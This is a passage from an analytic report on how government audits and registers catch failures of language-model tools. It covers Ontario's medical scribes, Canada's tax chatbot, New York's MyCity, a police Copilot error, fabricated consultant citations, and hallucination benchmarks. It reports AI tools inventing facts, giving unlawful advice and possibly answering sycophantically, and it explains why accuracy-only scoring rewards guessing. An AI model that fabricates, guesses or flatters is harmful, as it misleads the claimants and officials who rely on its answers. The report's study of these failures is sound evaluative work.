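The same Ontario audit contains the clearest evidence of hallucination. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes for doctors and other health workers. Before approving them, it sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings of appointments. Medical professionals then compared each system's notes with the recordings.

The auditors didn't run the scribes themselves. They read the evaluators' comments and counted the approved systems with each kind of error:

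| Error in the notes | Approved systems, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information, such as a blood test that nobody had ordered | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one recording | 17 |
| Missed such details in both recordings | 6 |

One invented entry was that the doctor had found "no masses", although nobody in the recording had mentioned masses. Another doctor reading that note might skip an examination the patient needs.

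These figures count systems, so they aren't error rates. A scribe that got one drug wrong in two appointments counts the same as one that got several wrong. Real performance could be worse, because suppliers produced the notes unobserved on their own premises and could have run each recording several times before choosing which note to submit. They did have to attest that they hadn't edited the notes.

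Supply Ontario knew about the errors and approved the systems anyway, because accuracy hardly affected the result. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the second stage of the competition, or about 4%, while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159. The pass mark was 371 points and no criterion had a minimum score, so a supplier could have passed with zero for accuracy. The approved suppliers scored an average of 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

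Ontario's score was for procurement, not impact assessment, but as with the federal questionnaire's safeguards discount, good answers on one subject could make up for bad answers on another. Ontario's buyers went further than the federal form requires by testing for false statements and awarding points for the result, but they gave the result too little weight to change the decision.

The auditors recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score. Supply Ontario rejected the first recommendation, saying its existing weights were appropriate, and accepted the second, which was probably more useful. If accuracy had been worth 100 points and the pass mark had stayed at 70% of the total, a supplier with zero for accuracy could still have passed on its other scores. A high enough minimum would rule that supplier out.

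Doctors had guidelines telling them to check the notes, but the systems didn't have to make them confirm they had done so. Supply Ontario agreed to look into requiring this confirmation and to consider live demonstrations in future competitions.

### Canada's tax chatbot

Federal auditors in Canada tested Charlie, a chatbot on the Canada Revenue Agency's website that answers general questions about taxes and benefits. They asked it six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two correctly, while other public AI tools answered five of the six correctly, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025).

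Six questions can show that a problem exists, but they are too few to measure how common it is. For two correct answers out of six, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true accuracy rates reasonably consistent with that result) runs from about 4% to 78%. For five out of six, it runs from about 36% to almost 100%. These ranges overlap too much to conclude from the test that the public tools were better.

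Charlie was a rule-based chatbot, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so its wrong answers weren't hallucinations by a language model either. But the agency was also running a trial version of a generative chatbot, which answered more than 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). The agency planned to expand this chatbot's sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 by early November. Taxpayers can't judge how reliable the generative version is from the auditors' result for Charlie.

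The auditors didn't mention an impact assessment in their findings on Charlie. Canada's directive doesn't cover the agency, so a tool that answers the public's tax questions can operate without a federal impact level.

The audit was mainly about human agents. Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 167 calls with general questions. Agents answered accurately 17% of the time on individual taxes, 56% on benefits and 54% on business taxes. The chatbot, Charlie, answered 33% of its six questions accurately. Karen Hogan, the auditor general, told reporters that Charlie was "a little more accurate" than an agent on personal taxes, CJME reported. But four of the six questions were about benefits and business taxes, where agents scored higher than 33%.

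The agency had been reporting accuracy and call quality rates above 87% since 2019. Most of its calls are about a caller's own account. In the auditors' sample of recorded calls on individual taxes, agents were accurate on 93% of account questions but only 50% of general ones. The high overall rates hid poor answers to general questions, the only kind Charlie takes. A department's single accuracy figure for a language model could hide a similar weakness, for instance if the model does well on common questions and badly on rare exceptions.

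The agency accepted all the audit's recommendations. The one on accuracy dealt with training and evaluating human agents, and the auditors made no separate recommendation about testing the chatbot.

### Which methods found which failures

The table covers five of the audits. It leaves out GAO's counts because they measure agencies' reported use of generative AI, not how well it works.

| Audit | Source of the evidence | False or missing information | Weakness in oversight |
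|---|---|---|---|
| VA, 2026 | Interviews, documents and a database search | Not measured | Clinical use outside the high-impact class; no way to trace AI errors |
| Netherlands, 2024 | Organisations' own answers | Not measured | No weighing of risks for more than half of systems |
| Queensland, 2025 | Policies, risk assessments and controls | Not measured | Required assessment missing; no monitoring of use |
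| Ontario, 2026 | Records of someone else's tests | Inventions, wrong drugs and omissions | Accuracy worth about 4% of the score, with no minimum |
| Canada, 2025 | Questions put to the chatbot | Four wrong answers out of six | No finding on impact assessment |

Auditors who relied on documents found missing assessments, doubtful classifications and gaps in monitoring. Asking VA GPT a few questions wouldn't have revealed that the department had no way to trace the tool's errors. But documents can show how a model fails only if someone has tested it and kept the results. Ontario's auditors could count hallucinations because Supply Ontario had commissioned a test. The VA inspectors found no similar test results for the chat tools and had to cite a study of another system.

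None of the five audits tested for sycophancy or goal misgeneralization. Ontario used the same recordings for every system, and none included a doctor pressing the scribe to change a note. The Canadian auditors could easily have tested for sycophancy by asking Charlie's generative successor each question twice, once neutrally and once with a taxpayer's mistaken belief included.

There is also little evidence on drift. The VA and Queensland audits found gaps in monitoring that would make drift hard to notice, but neither compared a tool's answers on two dates. Repeating the Canadian questions each month would be a start, although with only six questions, a change of one or two correct answers could easily be chance.

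Five audits are too few to estimate how often assessments miss these failures across governments. Auditors also tend to choose subjects where they expect trouble, so departments with better controls may be underrepresented. The findings are strongest as evidence about the departments and tools the auditors examined.

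## Failures in use, traced back to the assessments

Auditors found some of the known failures of language models in government. Many of the others came to light because a reporter, an academic or a judge checked a statement and found that it was false. Tracing the false statement back to any earlier assessment or register entry shows whether a question on a form could have prevented the failure.

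### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to tell business owners about the city's rules. The city announced it alongside a plan for responsible AI. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* of the announcement, a speaker calls for "properly governed AI" and then introduces the chatbot as an example of what AI can do for city government.

In early 2024, reporters from the news sites The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), its answers implied that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers. It also said a business could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. An owner who followed this advice would have broken the law. Nobody knows how many did,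 and a waiter who lost tips would have had little reason to suspect a chatbot.

The city left the chatbot running. Mayor Eric Adams said it needed real-world use to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The main visible change that week was a stronger warning on the page, which now told users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice (THE CITY, 2024), even though the tool was built to explain the law to businesses.

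In October 2024 a city council member asked Alex Foard, an official at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, how the chatbot had been tested before its launch. Foard didn't know and offered to ask the team, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024). Foard said that newer models had reduced the errors but had no figure. A year after the chatbot went live, the office also hadn't settled how it would assess the risks of AI tools. Foard said it was "too early" to describe the steps, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Responsibility for AI risk assessment and potential public disclosure* (2024).

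The office later gave auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary was too brief to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025).

### What the register recorded

A local law requires New York City agencies to list their algorithmic tools every year, though the city has no scored questionnaire like Canada's. The chatbot first appeared in the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024), about six months after its launch. The entry names the model and both suppliers, which is more than Canada's pay department disclosed about its assistant.

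The next two entries are in reports by the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (2025) and in its *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

| Year covered | OpenAI model | Type of analysis or computation | Reported change | Accuracy or known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Speech and language processing | First entry | No field |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Data generation | New model and security updates | No field |
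| 2025 | GPT-4o | Ranking | Added articles from 311, the city's information line | No field |

None of the forms has a field for testing either. An official could therefore have completed the first entry truthfully in March 2024, the month the two news sites published the chatbot's unlawful advice.

The change from "data generation" to "ranking" made the entry less accurate. The register defines ranking as putting items from an existing collection in order, as a search engine does, but MyCity wrote new text. The 2025 form also added a field for autonomy, and the office marked the chatbot "fully autonomous". This was useful information because no member of staff checked an answer before a business owner read it, but the label didn't trigger any further requirement.

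The Office of Technology and Innovation ran both the chatbot and the register. The office cannot independently verify every agency's entries, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024).

Canada's questionnaire probably wouldn't have caught the bad advice from New York's MyCity chatbot. The chatbot made no administrative decisions, so it could have fallen outside Canada's federal directive. If New York had completed the form anyway, the chatbot would have scored few points for data because it wasn't designed to collect identifying information. The most relevant question is about the harm from wrongly including or overlooking someone, which doesn't fit an employer who gets bad advice about tips.

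### An accuracy figure that depends on the denominator

Asking about accuracy might not have been enough either. The city told the comptroller that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and had almost no hallucinations, and would presumably have put the same figure on a form. But the city had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts recorded with a response. When the comptroller divided by the number of questions people asked, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. At roughly 1,100 questions a month, that leaves about 80 to 170 a month without an accurate answer.

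User feedback didn't show what share of the answers were wrong. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but left only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The city preferred to count complaints as a share of all responses, which gives a little over 2% but treats every unrated response as satisfactory. The comptroller counted them as a share of ratings, which gives 71%, but annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating.

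The comptroller's staff also asked the chatbot questions themselves. It declined to answer one about business waste, then answered it in detail when they asked again. It failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but gave a full answer when they changed the word order. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The comptroller pointed out that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English. The city's own report for August had recorded no inconsistent answers.

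Many of these later failures were refusals. After the 2024 reporting, the city apparently limited which questions the chatbot would answer, and in 2025 the chatbot was refusing to answer questions about rubbish collection and business licences. The limits may have reduced the unlawful advice while making the chatbot less useful, but the city's figures don't show whether they did.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration took the chatbot down by 4 February 2026. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and presented the closure as a way to save money. According to The Markup, a member of the transition team had read the news reports and suggested the chatbot as a budget cut. The reporting therefore helped to end the chatbot, almost two years later. The risk assessment process and the register played no known part in the closure.

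### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 a safety group run by Birmingham City Council advised Aston Villa, a football club, not to admit away supporters to a match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. After public criticism, the police wrote a report for a further meeting on 24 October. The report cited a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham as evidence about the visiting fans, but that match never happened.

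Someone at the force told the chief inspector of constabulary that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told the inspectors and Parliament that the force hadn't used AI for the report. He had blamed a Google search, then apologised to MPs and named Copilot, according to a Guardian article reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026).

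The safety group had already decided on the ban eight days before the meeting that considered the police report with the false match. The group planned to use the report to reconsider the question from scratch, so the error could have helped to keep the ban in place. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, overstates the error's role in an AI-generated summary, *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). The summary states that the false information led to the ban. It also states that the police used Copilot to draft the report, but Cooke describes using it for a search.

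Police regarded disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024 as the "tipping point" for the ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. If an officer ran that query before 16 October, Copilot may have affected the original decision. Police had other reasons for concern, including intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visiting fans.

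Cooke found at least eight inaccuracies in the written report. Many of them look like ordinary human exaggeration, and a reader couldn't have told which ones came from a machine. The police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, whereas the Dutch police described a Maccabi fan being thrown into a canal. The report also gave the number of Dutch officers deployed as 5,000, a figure the Dutch police had mentioned when discussing a different match, in Paris.

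Both Cooke and the committee concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the police's case. Sycophancy may therefore have played a part. An officer who already believed the fans were dangerous might have asked Copilot a leading question and received an answer that supported that belief. The published findings don't include the prompt, so outsiders can't tell whether a neutral question would have produced the same answer.

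Guildford's denial suggests that the force hadn't assessed Copilot for this kind of work. Better questions on a form would not have helped, because the force was very unlikely to fill one in when its chief constable didn't know that officers were using AI to gather evidence. Britain's transparency standard, which covers central government tools, didn't help either. The force did have one suitable safeguard, a dedicated intelligence structure that should have validated the material. Looking up West Ham's fixtures would have been enough to find the mistake. But some of the report bypassed that structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in writing the report.

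Guildford retired. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, reported that the acting chief constable, Scott Green, suspended Copilot across the force to avoid hallucinations. The police watchdog began an investigation, the subject of the Home Affairs Committee's *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct* (2026), dated 26 August.

### False references from a consultant

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report that it had paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000 to produce. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed invented references in the report and told journalists. Deloitte replaced the report in October and agreed to refund part of the fee.

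Deloitte removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes in the new version of its report, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). The original also included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, Azure OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). The department said Deloitte had reviewed the original and confirmed that "some footnotes and references were incorrect".

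A government impact assessment starts with a system the government plans to use. Here the department was buying a report, and the language model was the supplier's. A department could answer every question about its own AI systems correctly and still publish the invented judgment. It would have been more useful than an assessment to require Deloitte by contract to disclose its use of AI and check every reference, or to have an official spend an afternoon checking the footnotes.

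Deloitte faced a similar allegation in Canada the following month. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a provincial government's report on nurse and doctor shortages that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. Real names make a false reference harder to spot, because a reader who searches for the author will find an actual expert in the field.

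### US federal cases in 2026

Courts are well placed to expose invented sources, since each side has a reason to check the other's citations. In 2026 a federal judge found that the US Department of Health and Human Services had based its teenage pregnancy policy on studies that don't exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). The citations appeared in calls for grant applications, and Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) attributes them to AI. Nonexistent studies are a typical hallucination, although people can invent them too.

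Crosscheck notes that the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and the department had none. If staff did use a language model, this is a plausible way for it to fail, because a model asked for studies that support a conclusion may cite ones that don't exist.

The same department classed 2 of its 447 AI uses as high-impact. Staff who draft a grant notice with an ordinary chatbot would probably see that as office work, and agencies can report such uses as a group. Readers of the inventory therefore get no warning about a particular document, even when organisations' funding depends on it.

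In November 2026 the Department of Justice's internal ethics watchdog found that two department lawyers had broken conduct rules by misusing AI, and that one had made false statements to a court about it. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026) cites Bloomberg Law for the finding. The lawyers' professional duties covered the misuse whether or not anyone had assessed the tool, because those duties apply to whoever signs the document, regardless of the software used. But they can be enforced only after someone has found the error.

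### Has a review ever stopped a launch?

No confirmed case is known in which an impact assessment or pre-launch review stopped a government language model or changed how it was deployed, though a few cases come close.

In March 2025 the City of Vancouver (2025) announced a slight delay to a public chatbot pilot. An AI committee with members from the city's legal, privacy, risk and equity teams oversees such tools. The committee may have caused the delay by asking for changes, but software projects run late for many reasons.

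New York tested a language model on its telephone information line for 21 days in 2024. It limited the trial to people who dialled 211, a less prominent number than the main 311 line. The tool is absent from the next year's register, and the city gave no reason. It may have failed the trial, cost too much or reached its planned end. The trial exposed far fewer people to mistakes than MyCity's public launch did.

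The US Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every high-impact use of AI that didn't meet the requirements. This is the strongest sign that such rules can stop a system, but the statement covers all kinds of AI and doesn't identify a language model that failed a test.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that reviews never work. A department that drops a chatbot after a bad test has little reason to publicise it. Canada publishes the assessment a department completes before launch, so a project abandoned earlier may never appear. Successful reviews are so much harder to find than failures that only departments' internal records could show how common they are.

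### Why invented facts dominate the cases

A case report can prove that a failure got past whatever checks existed, but not how often that happens, because nobody knows how many correct answers the same tool gave or how many wrong ones went unnoticed. West Midlands officers might have run ten Copilot searches or ten thousand in the month it produced a nonexistent football match, so we can't calculate an error rate from that one mistake.

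Collections of cases don't solve this. The AI Incident Database's entry on West Midlands Police reproduces a newspaper article, so the database's coverage depends partly on what newspapers print. Bhattacharya's *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (2026) gathers five cases of AI errors in official or quasi-official documents. Because the article is about hallucinations, it can't show that they are more common than other failures.

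Invented facts are also the easiest failure for an outsider to prove. Rudge needed only the published report and a library catalogue. To prove sycophancy, Rudge would have needed the prompts, which governments and their suppliers rarely publish, and a second conversation that asked the question neutrally. A sycophantic answer can also mislead while being entirely true, for example by listing only the evidence that an officer hoped to find. The officer is best placed to notice the omission, but has little reason to look for it once the answer has confirmed the hunch.

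Goal misgeneralization is even harder to recognise from a single incident. If a chatbot discourages people from applying for a benefit, a journalist can report the bad advice but can't tell from it whether the chatbot learned the wrong goal. The journalist would probably call the advice a hallucination or a glitch.

Drift rarely makes news because each answer can look normal on its own. MyCity is the best-documented possible case, since the city replaced the chatbot's model in 2024 and expanded its sources in 2025. The register recorded both changes, but its entries include no comparison of answers from before and after, so a business owner who had relied on the chatbot in 2023 couldn't tell from them whether its advice had improved or worsened.

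## Measuring false statements

Case reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, and few of the forms include a question about it. Measuring it requires giving the tool a fixed set of questions and checking every answer against a reliable source.

### Wrong facts and unsupported statements

A model makes a factual error when it states something false. A model that works from supplied documents can also make a grounding error, which is a statement that the documents don't support. If a veteran's file mentions a knee injury but no hospital, a summary that says a military hospital treated him contains a grounding error, even if the hospital did treat him. Conversely, if a department forgets to remove last year's guidance, an assistant can accurately quote an outdated benefit rate from it, which is a factual error but not a grounding error.

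Grounding errors matter most for tools like Canada's, because the Claim Summary Tool works from a veteran's records and the pay assistant works from collective agreements. Many such tools use retrieval, in which software searches a collection for passages that match the question and the model writes an answer from them. Retrieval gives the model better material, but if the search returns the wrong page, the model can summarise it accurately and still give a wrong answer.

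A model that answers well from memory may do badly when working from documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models both ways. OpenAI's o3 got 57% of the memory questions right but passed only 36% of the document tasks, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% and 62%. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the order of the two models reversed. A department that chose a summarising tool by its general-knowledge score could pick the worse one.

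### From questions to an error rate

Suppose a department wants to test a benefits assistant. Its officials collect 200 questions that claimants have asked, and make sure to include rare cases such as a widow who has lived abroad. They withhold the questions from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the assistant to them.

Two experts then write a reference answer to each question and cite the regulation behind it. This takes longer than it sounds because many questions are ambiguous. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) threw out 115 of 251 groups of simple test questions after an audit found problems such as unclear wording or a wrong reference answer.

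The department runs the assistant with the same instructions and documents that its staff use. A person or another language model then compares each answer with the reference and marks it correct, wrong or declined. There may also be a mark for partly correct answers. Using a model is much cheaper, but people need to regrade a sample so that the department knows how often the model's marks are wrong.

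Suppose the assistant answers 170 of 200 questions correctly and 6 wrongly, and declines the other 24. The department should report all three rates, which are 85% correct, 3% wrong and 12% declined. Reporting only "85% accurate" would not show whether the other 15% were invented rules or referrals to a caseworker. The department should also give a confidence interval. For 6 wrong answers out of 200, the 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the assistant might give between 140 and 640 wrong answers to 10,000 similar questions.

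### Current results for knowledge from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law. Software generated the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them until only an expert would be likely to know the answers. The models get no documents or search tool and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades the answers. On a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong.

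The test produces three figures:

- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)
- net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is that 12% divided by the 21% it didn't answer correctly, or about 57%. An official who saw only the 57% might conclude that the model makes up more than half its answers.

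A low hallucination rate can mislead in the other direction, because a model could achieve one while knowing almost nothing. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. For 92% of the questions it didn't get right, it declined to answer or gave a partial answer, which is good behaviour.

Models have improved a great deal on this test. In November 2025 only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 67 didn't come from an easier test. But the questions are still unusually hard, so the 12% doesn't show how often the model would be wrong on ordinary questions about office hours or application forms.

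### Why scoring can reward guessing

Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly on the earlier version of the test, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. It also attempted more of the questions it could not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Wrong answers rose from about 22% to 24% of all questions, which cancelled the gain. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would show only the improvement.

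*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such league tables are one reason models keep making things up. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests therefore end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

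"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the test instructions. The tester chooses a confidence threshold *t*, then gives one point for a right answer, zero for no answer, and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. If the probability of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The AA-Omniscience net score deducts one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. A benefits office would probably want a higher threshold, since a claimant who gets no answer can telephone, but one who gets a wrong answer may not know to.

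OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy than the other model, even though it was wrong nearly three times as often. This is good evidence that accuracy can hide guessing, but weaker evidence that scoring models on accuracy causes them to guess, because OpenAI changed many other things between the two models.

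Kalai and colleagues also explain where false statements come from. A model begins by learning to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. By their calculation, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. An obscure exemption that appears in only one regulation may be similar.

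*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises two other explanations for false statements: a proof that no language model can be right about every possible input, and research in which the people who rate answers during training preferred answers that agreed with them. OpenAI disputes the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that a model can always decline to answer.

Retrieval reduces hallucinations but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still favours guessing over saying "I don't know". A department could create the same incentive by accident if it paid a supplier for each correct answer and deducted nothing for wrong ones.

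### Current results for supplied documents

Cheng and colleagues' document test is closer to what a summarising tool does. People wrote requests about real documents, some tens of thousands of words long, from fields such as medicine, law and finance. Each request came with an instruction to answer only from the document. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, graded every response. A response failed if it contained even one claim that the document didn't support. It also failed if it was too vague to be useful, which stops a model from scoring well by writing almost nothing.

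| Model | Responses that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | ±2.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | ±2.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | ±2.1 points |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | ±3.3 points |
| o3 | 36.2% | ±2.2 points |

The best of these models failed about a quarter of the time on a task that many officials would consider safe because the model was given the correct information. Not all of the failures were fabrications, and a long response with one unsupported clause counts as a complete failure. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

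The graders also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared two grading models with human raters on 320 responses, and the models agreed with the humans on 76% and 72% of them. The published rates imply that the human raters judged 252 of the responses (79%) to be fully supported. The grading models passed 77% and 64%, an average of about 70%. A grading error of this size could move a model's score by several points. The ±2 confidence interval in the table doesn't include this error, because it covers only the chance variation in which questions were in the test.

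### The same question sixteen times

Most tests give a model one try at each question, but a public chatbot gets the same question thousands of times in slightly different words. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, tested how this repetition affects accuracy. They wrote 136 groups of four near-identical questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They had 18 models answer every question six times, then used the results to calculate each model's chance of getting 16 out of 16 tries right on a group, with four tries at each version.

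| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

On a single try, Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Over 16 tries it was 29 points behind.

The five best models averaged about 97% on a single try and 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. If their errors had fallen at random, the second figure would have been nearer 60%, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A tester who asks each question once will find the consistent failures but can easily miss an error that occurs one time in six.

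Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so their test doesn't measure hallucination. On text alone, the nine best models were right on all 16 tries for 83% to 97% of the groups. The image results still matter to an office whose claimants send photographs of letters. The variation between wordings also resembles what New York's auditors found when they typed "nyc" instead of "NYC".

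### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published more about the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat than any department in the earlier sections has about its own tools. The Government Digital Service built the chatbot, starting with a prototype in 2023. According to its *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the answers weren't accurate enough for a government site, and a few were hallucinations.

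The team then set six criteria, listed in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Three of them separate problems that a single accuracy figure would combine. Groundedness means the answer sticks to the retrieved pages, factual accuracy means its facts are correct, and factual completeness means it includes every necessary detail. The others are relevance and answer rate, reliability, and reputational safety. A change to the system had to improve at least one criterion without worsening any other. The team used a grading model for routine tests, had experts read conversations, and monitored live answers.

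GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed were correct on part of the question. So the remaining 10% isn't a hallucination rate, and the service hasn't published one.

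It also gave no confidence interval and didn't specify which answers the 90% was based on. If they were the 1,338 answers the team reviewed in its second pilot, the interval would run from about 88% to 91.5%. Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only the questions it answered, then of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 get none. New York and its comptroller also disagreed about what the denominator should include.

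User ratings would have been a poor substitute for these tests. Between the prototype and the second pilot, the share of users who found Chat useful rose from nearly 70% to 73%, while accuracy improved much more. The 73% probably comes from a survey with only 45 responses, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 84%.

The Government Digital Service launched Chat for users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026, according to its announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). That month the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people who can't afford an adviser, tried Chat on common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that Chat gave a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, Chat said no capital gains tax would be due. The law generally treats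 such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a large tax bill.

Careful graders could disagree on whether another answer should pass. A user with a pension of £33,000 asked about repaying a winter heating payment, and Chat replied that there was no need. That is right if the pension is the user's only income, but wrong if other income takes the total above £35,000. Later in the answer, Chat suggested checking the total.

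LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90% for tax, but LITRG gave no rate and its sample was small. The two findings are compatible, since an average across all topics can hide a weak one. Jackson and colleagues found that the best model also varied by subject, with models from three companies leading in different ones. So a department can use suppliers' general scores to make a shortlist, but it still has to test the tools on its own questions. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, has made this easier for questions about public services by building a test called CitizenQuery-UK. ODI has released the code and data, and plans to keep the questions up to date.

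### What reviewers leave behind

Most of the assessments rely on a person to catch whatever the tool gets wrong. How much protection this gives depends on a number that the forms don't request, the share of errors that reviewers catch:

undetected errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught)

If a tool writes 10,000 summaries, 3% contain an error, and reviewers catch 60% of those, 120 faulty summaries get through (10,000 × 0.03 × 0.4).

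| Error rate | Nobody checks | 30% caught | 60% caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| 3% | 300 | 210 | 120 | 30 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 400 | 100 |

If a tool writes 10,000 summaries with a 3% error rate and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones, 120 faulty summaries get through. A tool with a 1% error rate and no reviewer lets through 100. A department choosing between a better model and a second reviewer therefore needs to know both the error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch. This comparison treats all errors alike, but reviewers probably catch the obvious ones first. The 120 they miss may be more plausible than the 180 they catch, and harder to correct later.

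The 60% is an assumption, since the Canadian departments haven't published a figure. Automation bias is a reason to expect a low figure. At a 3% error rate, an official reads about 33 summaries for every faulty one, and may start to skim after finding nothing wrong all morning. The share can also vary within one office, because a rule like the Claim Summary Tool's requires officials to read the whole file for some claims but not others.

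The grading models that Cheng and colleagues used offer one indirect comparison. Human raters considered 68 of the 320 responses faulty. Based on the published rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of these (49%) and GPT-5 caught 46 (68%). But GPT-5 also rejected 69 of the 252 sound responses, compared with 42 for Gemini. An official who investigated every warning from such a checker would spend much of the day on sound summaries. These results are for software, and a human reviewer might do better or worse.

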